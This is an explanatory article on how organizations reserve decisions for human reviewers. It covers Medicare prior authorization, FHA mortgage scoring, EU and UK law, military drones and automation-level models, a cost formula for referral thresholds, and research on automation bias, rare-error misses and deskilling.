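# Decisions reserved for humans: how organizations choose them and how the limits erode

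## What does it mean to reserve a decision for a human?

Organizations in medicine, lending, online media and the armed forces use software to score, sort and decide large numbers of cases, but most keep some decisions for people. A *reserved decision* is one that a rule, law or policy requires a person to make, whatever a machine recommends. In California, refusing to cover a treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary is a reserved decision. European Union law has a similar rule for complaints from users whose posts a platform has removed.

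A rule that reserves a decision for a human raises two separate questions: whether a person still makes the decision, and whether that person catches the machine's errors. For example, a clinician can sign every refusal the machine recommends and still miss most of the wrong ones.

### One request, from software to signature

On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for older people, began a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers a short list of non-emergency procedures that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers prone to waste or fraud. One is keyhole surgery on the knee (arthroscopy) for osteoarthritis.

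A surgeon in Ohio who wants to know in advance whether Medicare will pay for that operation can send the patient's records to the private company that handles Ohio's requests. The company checks that the patient, the surgeon and the procedure fall within the program, and then its software and clinicians compare the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states the aim of "auto-approvals" wherever possible, so a request that plainly meets the criteria should need little or no human attention.

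If a request seems to fail the criteria, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm the failure before the company may send a refusal. Passing the case from the software to the clinician is a *referral*, and the score or condition that triggers it is the *referral threshold*. An *adverse decision* is a decision against the person concerned, such as this refusal, the removal of a post or a military strike. An *override* is a human decision that differs from the machine's recommendation, such as when the clinician approves a request the software would have refused. If the clinician agrees with the software, the surgeon receives a letter with a detailed explanation, may resubmit any number of times, and may ask to argue the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if delay could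 endanger the patient.

A clinician's signature establishes who made the decision, but the organization still has to measure how well the clinician checked it. The obvious measure is the *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the human overrides the machine, and it can mislead. Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 recommended refusals, of which 50 are wrong, and overrides 20, including 15 of the wrong ones. The override rate is 2 percent. The *catch rate*, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, is 15 out of 50, or 30 percent, and 35 patients receive a wrong refusal signed by the clinician. If the software had made only 20 errors and the clinician had overridden exactly those, the override rate would still have been 2 percent, but the catch rate would have been 100 percent. To tell the two situations apart, an organization can place *seeded test cases*, whose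 right answers it already knows, in the reviewer's queue unannounced.

Both automation bias and working conditions can lead to low catch rates. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raises it as an objection to relying on clinician review in the Medicare pilot. In a *nominal review*, a person signs but has no time, information or authority to decide otherwise. A *workload cap*, a fixed limit on how many cases one reviewer may handle in a given time, gives the reviewer more time but not more information or authority.

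### By type, by case or by direction

Some limits cover a whole type of decision. Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Software may take down a post, but it may not decide the user's complaint alone. UK data protection law defines the type by consequence, covering any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. According to draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud can qualify, while recommending a film usually does not (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). A limit by type is simple to state, but people must then handle the easy cases as well as the hard ones.

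Other limits apply to individual cases, usually the uncertain or expensive ones. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages in the United States, has lenders run most applications through a statistical model. According to *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page from HUD, the FHA's parent department, the model returns either "Accept" or "Refer", and a "Refer" means that a human underwriter must assess the loan. In 2013, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* required full manual underwriting for loans that combined a credit score below 620 with a debt-to-income ratio above 43 percent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls this approach *selective human oversight*. The review finds human oversight most important in high-risk, ambiguous or unexpected situations and where nobody has a reliable right answer to check against. It lists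 when to involve a person, and which person, as open questions. The weakness of this approach is that cases are sorted before a person sees them, so a loan the model wrongly accepts may never reach an underwriter.

A limit by direction lets software approve requests but reserves denials for a person. California's 2024 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), allows a health plan's ordinary staff to approve a request, but only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny or modify one on grounds of medical necessity. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. This kind of limit can save a lot of human labor. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports 4.1 million full or partial denials that year among the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits, or 7.7 percent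 of requests. A rule like this would have reserved about one determination in thirteen for clinicians.

When a rule reserves refusals for a human, its reach depends largely on what counts as a refusal. California's wording includes delays. In the Medicare pilot, a request with an invalid patient number ends in a "dismissal", without a review of medical necessity.

Working systems combine these methods. The FHA's scorecard refers individual cases to a human underwriter, and FHA policy adds a rule based on the direction of the decision: no lender may deny a borrower solely on the model's risk assessment. When the scorecard accepts a loan, no underwriter has to review the credit part of the file, and the form carries the scorecard's identification number in place of an underwriter's. A person must still underwrite the property appraisal.

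### Before, during or after

Where the human comes in the process matters as much as which decisions are reserved. Engineers and soldiers speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", often loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines these terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but the person can stop or change it. Two neighboring levels on an older scale of automation illustrate the difference. At one level, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes in time. If the human does nothing, the computer acts only at the second of these levels.

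The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, could operate with or without a human approving each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself and that the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". In practice, the operator must make the final call on each potential target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. This requirement comes more from policy than from engineering.

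A person who reads logs or audits a sample afterwards can improve later decisions but cannot change those already in force. Baum and Laux count this kind of review as a delayed form of being on the loop. They draw the line at the moment a decision takes effect, so checking letters each night before the company sends them still counts as intervention in time. An appeal comes late but can reverse a single outcome, so it is easier to understand as a new decision with its own gate, which only people who complain reach.

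Baum and Laux also treat a compulsory signature as a gate, "however routine". This is right on the question of cause, and it means that even a perfect record of signatures does not show that anyone exercised judgment.

### Why organizations keep a person

The most familiar reason to reserve a decision for a human is that errors can do harm and a second look may catch some of them. This is a factual claim that can turn out to be false. Expert review adds expense and mental workload, reviewers disagree about what counts as correct, and a machine that is accurate enough may do better without them.

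Accountability is a different kind of reason to reserve a decision for a human. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls one condition of meaningful control "tracing," which means that someone must be able to follow the system's behavior back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Several rules build this in. California's statute requires that a denial letter to the physician include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The Federal Register notice for the FHA scorecard affirms that lenders remain solely responsible for the underwriting decision, whatever the model returned.

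People affected by a decision may also have a claim to be heard. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out safeguards that include the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) bases the same claim on dignity and argues that humans should keep the final say, or at least review decisions, in credit, health care, employment and criminal justice. Better accuracy does not answer this argument, because a person can be owed a hearing even when the machine was right.

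Many organizations also keep a human reviewer because a statute requires one, and a signature is the easiest way to show compliance. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the assurance of a human in the loop gets too little scrutiny, and cites the philosopher Eggert's objections to the popular idea of "meaningful human control", which concern compliance, dignity and responsibility. Dignity and responsibility are among the usual reasons for involving a person, but a reviewer who cannot change the outcome gives nobody a hearing and is hard to blame fairly.

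### The written limit and the practice

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and maintained that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no proof that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case. The court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and block, then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a human in the loop.

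The ICO's draft guidance sets criteria that address the same concern. The reviewer needs the training to understand the system's limits, must take account of the relevant facts, and must have the authority to alter the decision before it reaches the person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions are then made without human involvement. The ICO had already said in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Both conditions matter, since a reviewer of a very good system should agree with it most of the time.

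The Medicare pilot has also had trouble in practice. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that, in letters from the pilot's first three months, CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) describes widespread delays and denials of care. These problems do not establish whether a clinician looked properly at each refusal, which would take evidence about the reviews themselves.

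*Erosion* occurs when humans stop making a reserved decision in practice without an explicit, evidence-based choice to give it up. The written rule can remain in place. High volume is a common cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest form of control and warns that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". A *release* is an explicit choice, with stated evidence, to take a decision off the reserved list. The machine may end up with the same powers either way, but after a release people can identify that choice, check the grounds for it and reverse it.

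It is not always clear whether a real change counts as a release. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT company Cognizant, says the firm lets its software agents act alone more often as trust in them grows. If that trust is based on measured error rates, the change could qualify as a release. A long period without complaints would be a much weaker basis, because errors that nobody looks for seldom produce complaints.

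Legislatures can also change a limit. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old restriction on solely automated decisions. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The change took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new law permits a company to drop some human reviewers, but a company that wants to call this a release still has to find its own evidence that dropping them is safe.

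Decisions can also move back from machines to humans. The FHA removed a rule called RR14 from its scorecard in August 2016. In HUD's *FHA INFO 19-07* (2019), the agency acknowledged that the removal had contributed to a significant increase in the riskier loans it insured, and warned lenders that certain mortgages might again need manual underwriting from March 2019.

### Four sectors, one arrangement

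Decisions in medicine, credit, content moderation and the military are very different but are made in a similar way. Software recommends a decision about a case, a rule gives a person some part in the outcome, and the organization pays for that person's time while others bear the consequences of many of the errors. The conditions under which the person works vary widely.

| Sector | Volume | Time for a human decision | Reversibility | Who bears an error |
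|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Tens of millions of US coverage requests a year | Minutes in some clinical work, days for coverage | Appeals can reverse a refusal; lost treatment time may do lasting harm | Mainly the patient; the payer too, after a wrong approval |
| Credit | High for small loans, lower for mortgages | Often days | A refused applicant can try again; a bad loan may run for years | The applicant after a wrong refusal; borrower, lender or insurer after a default |
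| Content moderation | Highest of the four | Seconds or minutes for a post, far longer for some complaints | A platform can restore a post, though its audience may have gone | The author, or people harmed by what stays up |
| Military force | Lowest in peacetime, with sharp rises in war | Seconds to hours | None once a strike lands | The people struck, bystanders, or a force that acts too late |

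Where a human can defensibly be placed in a decision process depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. A platform can plausibly let software remove a post and have a person hear the complaint, provided someone hears it soon. However, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a 2026 question in the European Parliament, cites a report that proceedings over illegal content often went more than 90 or 180 days without a decision. Review after a military strike can lead to discipline for the people involved and improve the next decision, but only a gate or a usable veto protects the person in the target area.

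The sectors also differ in which errors organizations learn about. A lender sees which loans default but rarely learns that a refused applicant would have repaid. An insurer pays for its wrong approvals, but many of its wrong refusals go unnoticed unless a patient or doctor appeals.

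## Who draws the line, and by what criteria?

California's legislature wrote the rule on medical refusals, a federal agency wrote the one on manual underwriting, and Cognizant's managers decide how far to trust the firm's software agents. Many limits have more than one author. A legislature reserves a decision for humans, a regulator explains what counts as a human making it, and a manager decides how many people to hire for the work.

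### Legislators, professions, managers and vendors

Legislators tend to set the outer limits but leave key words undefined. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing but does not define "solely", so regulators and courts have had to define it, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's risk team. Armed forces often write their own limits, as the Pentagon did in Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Professional bodies play a less visible part. When California reserves a refusal for a licensed physician or another competent health professional, licensing boards decide who qualifies, and the profession's standards influence what counts as a careful review.

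Management sets the referral threshold, the number of reviewers and the time available for each case, and so determines what reserving a decision for humans means in practice. Some organizations automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, while others give each task to a person or a machine depending on which costs less. An older approach assigns each task to whichever does it better, and is based on a list of human and machine strengths that the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, objected that this comparison needs data from the particular setting, which mostly do not exist.

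The software vendor may also draw part of the line. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and some AI in medical devices. An organization that uses such a system must follow the vendor's instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the vendor specifies in those instructions which outputs a person must check, the organization has to accept that list or choose another product.

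### The usual criteria

Severity and reversibility are the most familiar criteria, and the AI Act combines them with others. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which require human oversight and other safeguards. The European Commission may add a use that falls within a listed area and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, under the conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. The Commission must also consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it, according to Springlex's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces further criteria: how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, how much people benefit from the system, and what redress the law already offers.

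Under the Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This rules out the argument that human involvement can safely wait because an appeal will correct any mistake. The Commission can also remove a use from the list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and its removal does not lower overall protection. Such a removal would resemble releasing a reserved decision, though it would lift a set of safeguards rather than a reservation on a particular decision.

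Novelty matters because a machine's record covers only the kinds of cases it has already handled. A credit model tested on salaried borrowers has no record for people with irregular incomes. Measured performance can justify either giving a decision to the machine or returning it to people. But the useful comparison is between the machine alone and the machine with a reviewer working at their normal pace, rather than between the machine and an unhurried expert.

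Liability gives an organization its own reason to keep a person in charge of a decision. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, keeps the user in command because the user is responsible for the task and because automation can fail. The chapter limits automation to functions where automating improves performance. Liability can also lead an organization to assign reviewers to the wrong cases. An insurer that pays for every wrong approval but for few of its wrong refusals has a financial reason to put its best reviewers on approvals.

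### Types and levels of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model of automation that divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each function to a different level. For decisions, the model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978.

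| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
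| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the human |

In the Medicare pilot, refusals are at about level 5 because a clinician must confirm them, while automatic approvals are at level 7 or above. Assigning a single level to the whole system would hide this difference.

Reserving one of the four functions, the decision, for a human can leave the others unprotected. Suppose software collects a patient's records, summarizes them and marks the passages that seem to fail the criteria. The clinician still makes the decision, but the software has acquired and analyzed the information. If the summary omits a failed course of physiotherapy, a clinician who reads only the summary will probably miss it too.

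Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens told designers to first consider how a given level of automation would affect the workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill decay of the people involved. Designers were to weigh the machine's reliability and how harmful a bad outcome would be only after that. This order is hard to follow because reliability is usually the first figure a vendor offers.

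The model is more useful as a vocabulary than for making predictions. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation.

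### When is a review worth its cost?

An organization can calculate its referral threshold by weighing the consequences of errors against the resources that review takes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this kind of expected-value reasoning to choose between a human and a machine for detecting failures. Their criterion requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones, and the underlying probability of a failure. Referral differs because the human comes after the machine and may correct its answer or make it worse.

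Five quantities are enough for a simple version:

- *p* is the chance that the machine's answer is wrong.
- *C* is the cost of an error.
- *q* is the catch rate.
- *h* is the cost of a review.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

Without a review, the expected cost of a case is *pC*. With a review, the organization pays *h*, still suffers the machine's errors that the reviewer misses, and suffers some new errors that the reviewer introduces:

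h + p(1 − q)C + (1 − p)fC

Review is worthwhile when this sum is smaller than *pC*. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides gives the referral rule:

**pqC > h + (1 − p)fC**

The left side is the value of the errors caught. The right side is the price of the review plus the damage it does. Solving for *p* gives the referral threshold:

p > (h + fC) / ((q + f)C)

In this example, an error costs $5,000, a review costs $20, and the reviewer changes 2 percent of correct answers to wrong ones. The table shows the threshold at three catch rates, and how much a review gains or loses when the machine has a 6 percent chance of being wrong.

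| Catch rate | Refer when the chance of error exceeds | Net value of a review at a 6 percent chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 3.9 percent | $66 gain |
| 40 percent | 5.7 percent | $6 gain |
| 20 percent | 10.9 percent | $54 loss |

The machine and the cases are the same in every row. If management doubles the reviewers' caseload and the catch rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, a review that used to save money starts to lose it. An analyst will then correctly report that the organization would do better without the review, and removing it will look rational because it was weakened. If a reviewer signs everything, both *q* and *f* are zero, and the review is never worth its expense under the rule.

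The analyst would be wrong to treat the catch rate as fixed. If the chance of error is 6 percent and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, a review is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $86. So if extra time restored the catch rate, the organization could spend up to four times as much on each review and still do better than with no review. A proposal to drop reviewers should include this comparison.

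In this example, most of the cost of review comes from the reviewers' mistakes. They spoil 2 percent of correct answers, which costs about $100 a case, five times the price of the review. Halving the 2 percent rate would lower the threshold from 3.9 to 2.3 percent at the higher catch rate, a larger reduction than making the reviews free would achieve.

The rule also gives a financial reason to set different limits for refusals and approvals. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $5,000 and a wrong approval only $1,000, with a catch rate of 60 percent and the other figures unchanged. Recommended refusals are then worth reviewing when the chance of error exceeds 1.3 percent, and recommended approvals only when it exceeds 17 percent. A law that reserves all refusals for humans, but no approvals, roughly follows this policy and is much easier to enforce.

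All of this depends on knowing *p* for each case. A machine's confidence score is a reliable guide to *p* only if, for example, about 6 percent of the cases with a stated 6 percent chance of error turn out to be wrong. An overconfident machine understates *p*, so its worst mistakes stay below the threshold.

### What the rule omits

The formula omits a person's right to a hearing and the value of having someone accountable for the decision. That accountability may justify assigning a person even when they correct few errors.

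The result also depends on whose costs *C* includes. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the patient $5,000 but the insurer only $200 in appeals and paperwork. If the insurer counted $200 for every error, it would refer cases with more than a 19 percent chance of error, but counting $5,000 would lower that threshold to 3.9 percent. Fines and damages can narrow this gap by shifting the cost to the organization that sets the threshold.

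Correlated errors are another problem for the rule. The catch rate is an average, and it may be lowest on the cases that mislead the machine, since a missing page in the file misleads both the machine and the human reviewer. Many cases can also go wrong at once. A 2 percent chance of error in each of 1,000 cases might mean about 20 scattered mistakes, or a 2 percent chance that a faulty update gets all 1,000 wrong. The expected cost is $100,000 either way, so the rule treats the two situations alike. But the second could lose the organization $5 million in a day, and it might reasonably pay for some human checking to notice the failure early.

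The method works worst for rare catastrophes, because nobody has enough data to estimate *p*. A machine that has made no errors in 3,000 independent cases could still have an error rate as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That bound may be good enough for small loans, but it is far too loose for a weapon that could hit a crowded building. When the worst possible harm is both irreversible and very large, a fixed rule that a person must decide is easier to defend than a threshold based on a guess at *p*.

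### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 sets no threshold of this kind. It mainly requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The supplier either builds them in or identifies them for the user organization to put in place.

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also be provided to them in a way that enables them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

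Most of Article 14 therefore reserves no decision for a human. A bank could meet these design requirements with a system that refuses loans by itself while a trained employee watches and can intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where the organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

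Article 14 requires conditions that help people catch errors, but it does not require that they actually catch them. It sets no minimum catch rate or workload cap and does not require planted test cases. Being aware of automation bias also does not ensure that people resist it. Article 26 requires the user organization to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, according to an article from the privacy association IAPP, teams point to an organizational chart and assume that it is enough.

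As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it without changing its wording. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Annex III uses include credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes.

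According to the amending regulation, the delay occurred because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026. For some regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where other EU safety law gives equal or better protection.

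A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, and further copies of the same model share the exemption. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. Private lenders have no such deadline, so a scoring model sold before December 2027 could stay outside Article 14 as long as its design does not change significantly.

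## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

The value of a review depends on the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch. This share can rarely be calculated from everyday records, because nobody knows which of the machine's answers were wrong. Researchers instead measure it by deliberately giving reviewers false advice and counting how often they still reach the right answer.

### Experiments with planted errors

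For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 images |
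|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The figures for wrong suggestions show how often the radiologists caught the machine's errors, and even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half. The radiologists also overrode nearly one in five of the right suggestions. A clinic that accepted every suggestion without checking it would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70 percent. On these figures, review by the two less experienced groups made the results worse, and review by the most experienced group barely changed them.

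*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to clinical practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, rather than with unaided reading, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 images even without a suggestion.

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had over twelve minutes to diagnose each of six written cases and were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them saw the unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9 percent on average. The other half saw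 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 percent. That average includes the three unaltered cases, so the drop on the flawed ones was probably larger.

Experience can protect people better than it did in the mammography experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Some scans had a harmless feature that the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times. People also defer more when they cannot easily confirm an answer from another source, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

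Courts are an exception to this pattern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, finds no evidence that judges over-rely on the scores. The first randomized field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no significant effect from providing the scores. A judge who pays little attention to a score will neither copy its errors nor benefit from it.

### When errors are rare

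Most organizations would not deploy a machine that was wrong 12 times in 40. A more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to find, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

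When targets are rare, searchers seem to want stronger evidence before they report one and to give up sooner on images where they have found nothing (Cox, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, 2026).

Suppose the same miss rates held for a person reviewing a machine's decisions. If the machine got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer would correct 84 and miss 16. If it got 10 wrong, the reviewer would correct 7 and miss 3. The better machine still leaves fewer errors, but the organization pays for 1,000 reviews to correct 7 cases, and the reviewer spends most of the day agreeing with the machine. The exact rates may not carry over, because reading a medical file differs from scanning an image.

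Unusual kinds of error are even harder to catch. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer who is good at spotting a machine's common mistakes may therefore miss a new type of failure.

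Some of the misses come from haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many of them disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer, which suggests letting reviewers reopen a case they have just closed. Adding cases with known targets and giving immediate feedback on them also reduces misses, but mainly for the kinds of target added, so seeded test cases may do little to help reviewers notice errors that nobody has thought of.

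### Is the pair better than either alone?

A reviewer who misses many errors could still be useful if the human and machine together did better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To make different tasks comparable, it expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

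| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73 percent accurate on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are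 also better at judging when to trust the machine.

This is a problem for reserved decisions, because organizations tend to automate a task when the machine does it well, and those are the cases where reviewers lowered accuracy. Such cases have probably become more common, because AI has improved greatly since June 2023. But where the law forbids the machine from deciding alone, the choice is between a person with the machine and a person without it, and people with the machine did substantially better on average.

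The averages combine experiments with very different results, and the tasks researchers chose may not resemble real work. They also provide little evidence about other ways to divide a task, because in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance, and their small average gain could have been due to chance.

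Another option is to combine answers that people and machines reach independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed humans and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI systems, because humans and machines made different errors that partly canceled out. Reviewers who have already read the machine's recommendation are less able to provide this benefit, since the recommendation may shape their answers.

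### Does using the machine weaken the reviewer?

All these comparisons treat human ability as fixed, but regular work with a machine may change it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to spot polyps during colonoscopies. After that, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

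The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The mix of patients changed too, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection rates fell most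 at the centers where they had been highest, and chance would produce some of that pattern. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of later examinations, a lower rate than before the AI arrived, which makes it more likely that something besides lost skill contributed to the drop.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose their skill at finding polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the decline might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal". The Polish results justify occasionally testing staff without the machine, but they do not establish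 that AI caused the decline.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argues that they depend on abilities people mostly lack. Agencies can easily satisfy policies that restrict "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human. Policies that give the human real discretion work only if people override the algorithm in the right cases. US judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and sometimes treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Seven of the documents call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it, and they tend to require explanations of the algorithm's output, which can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

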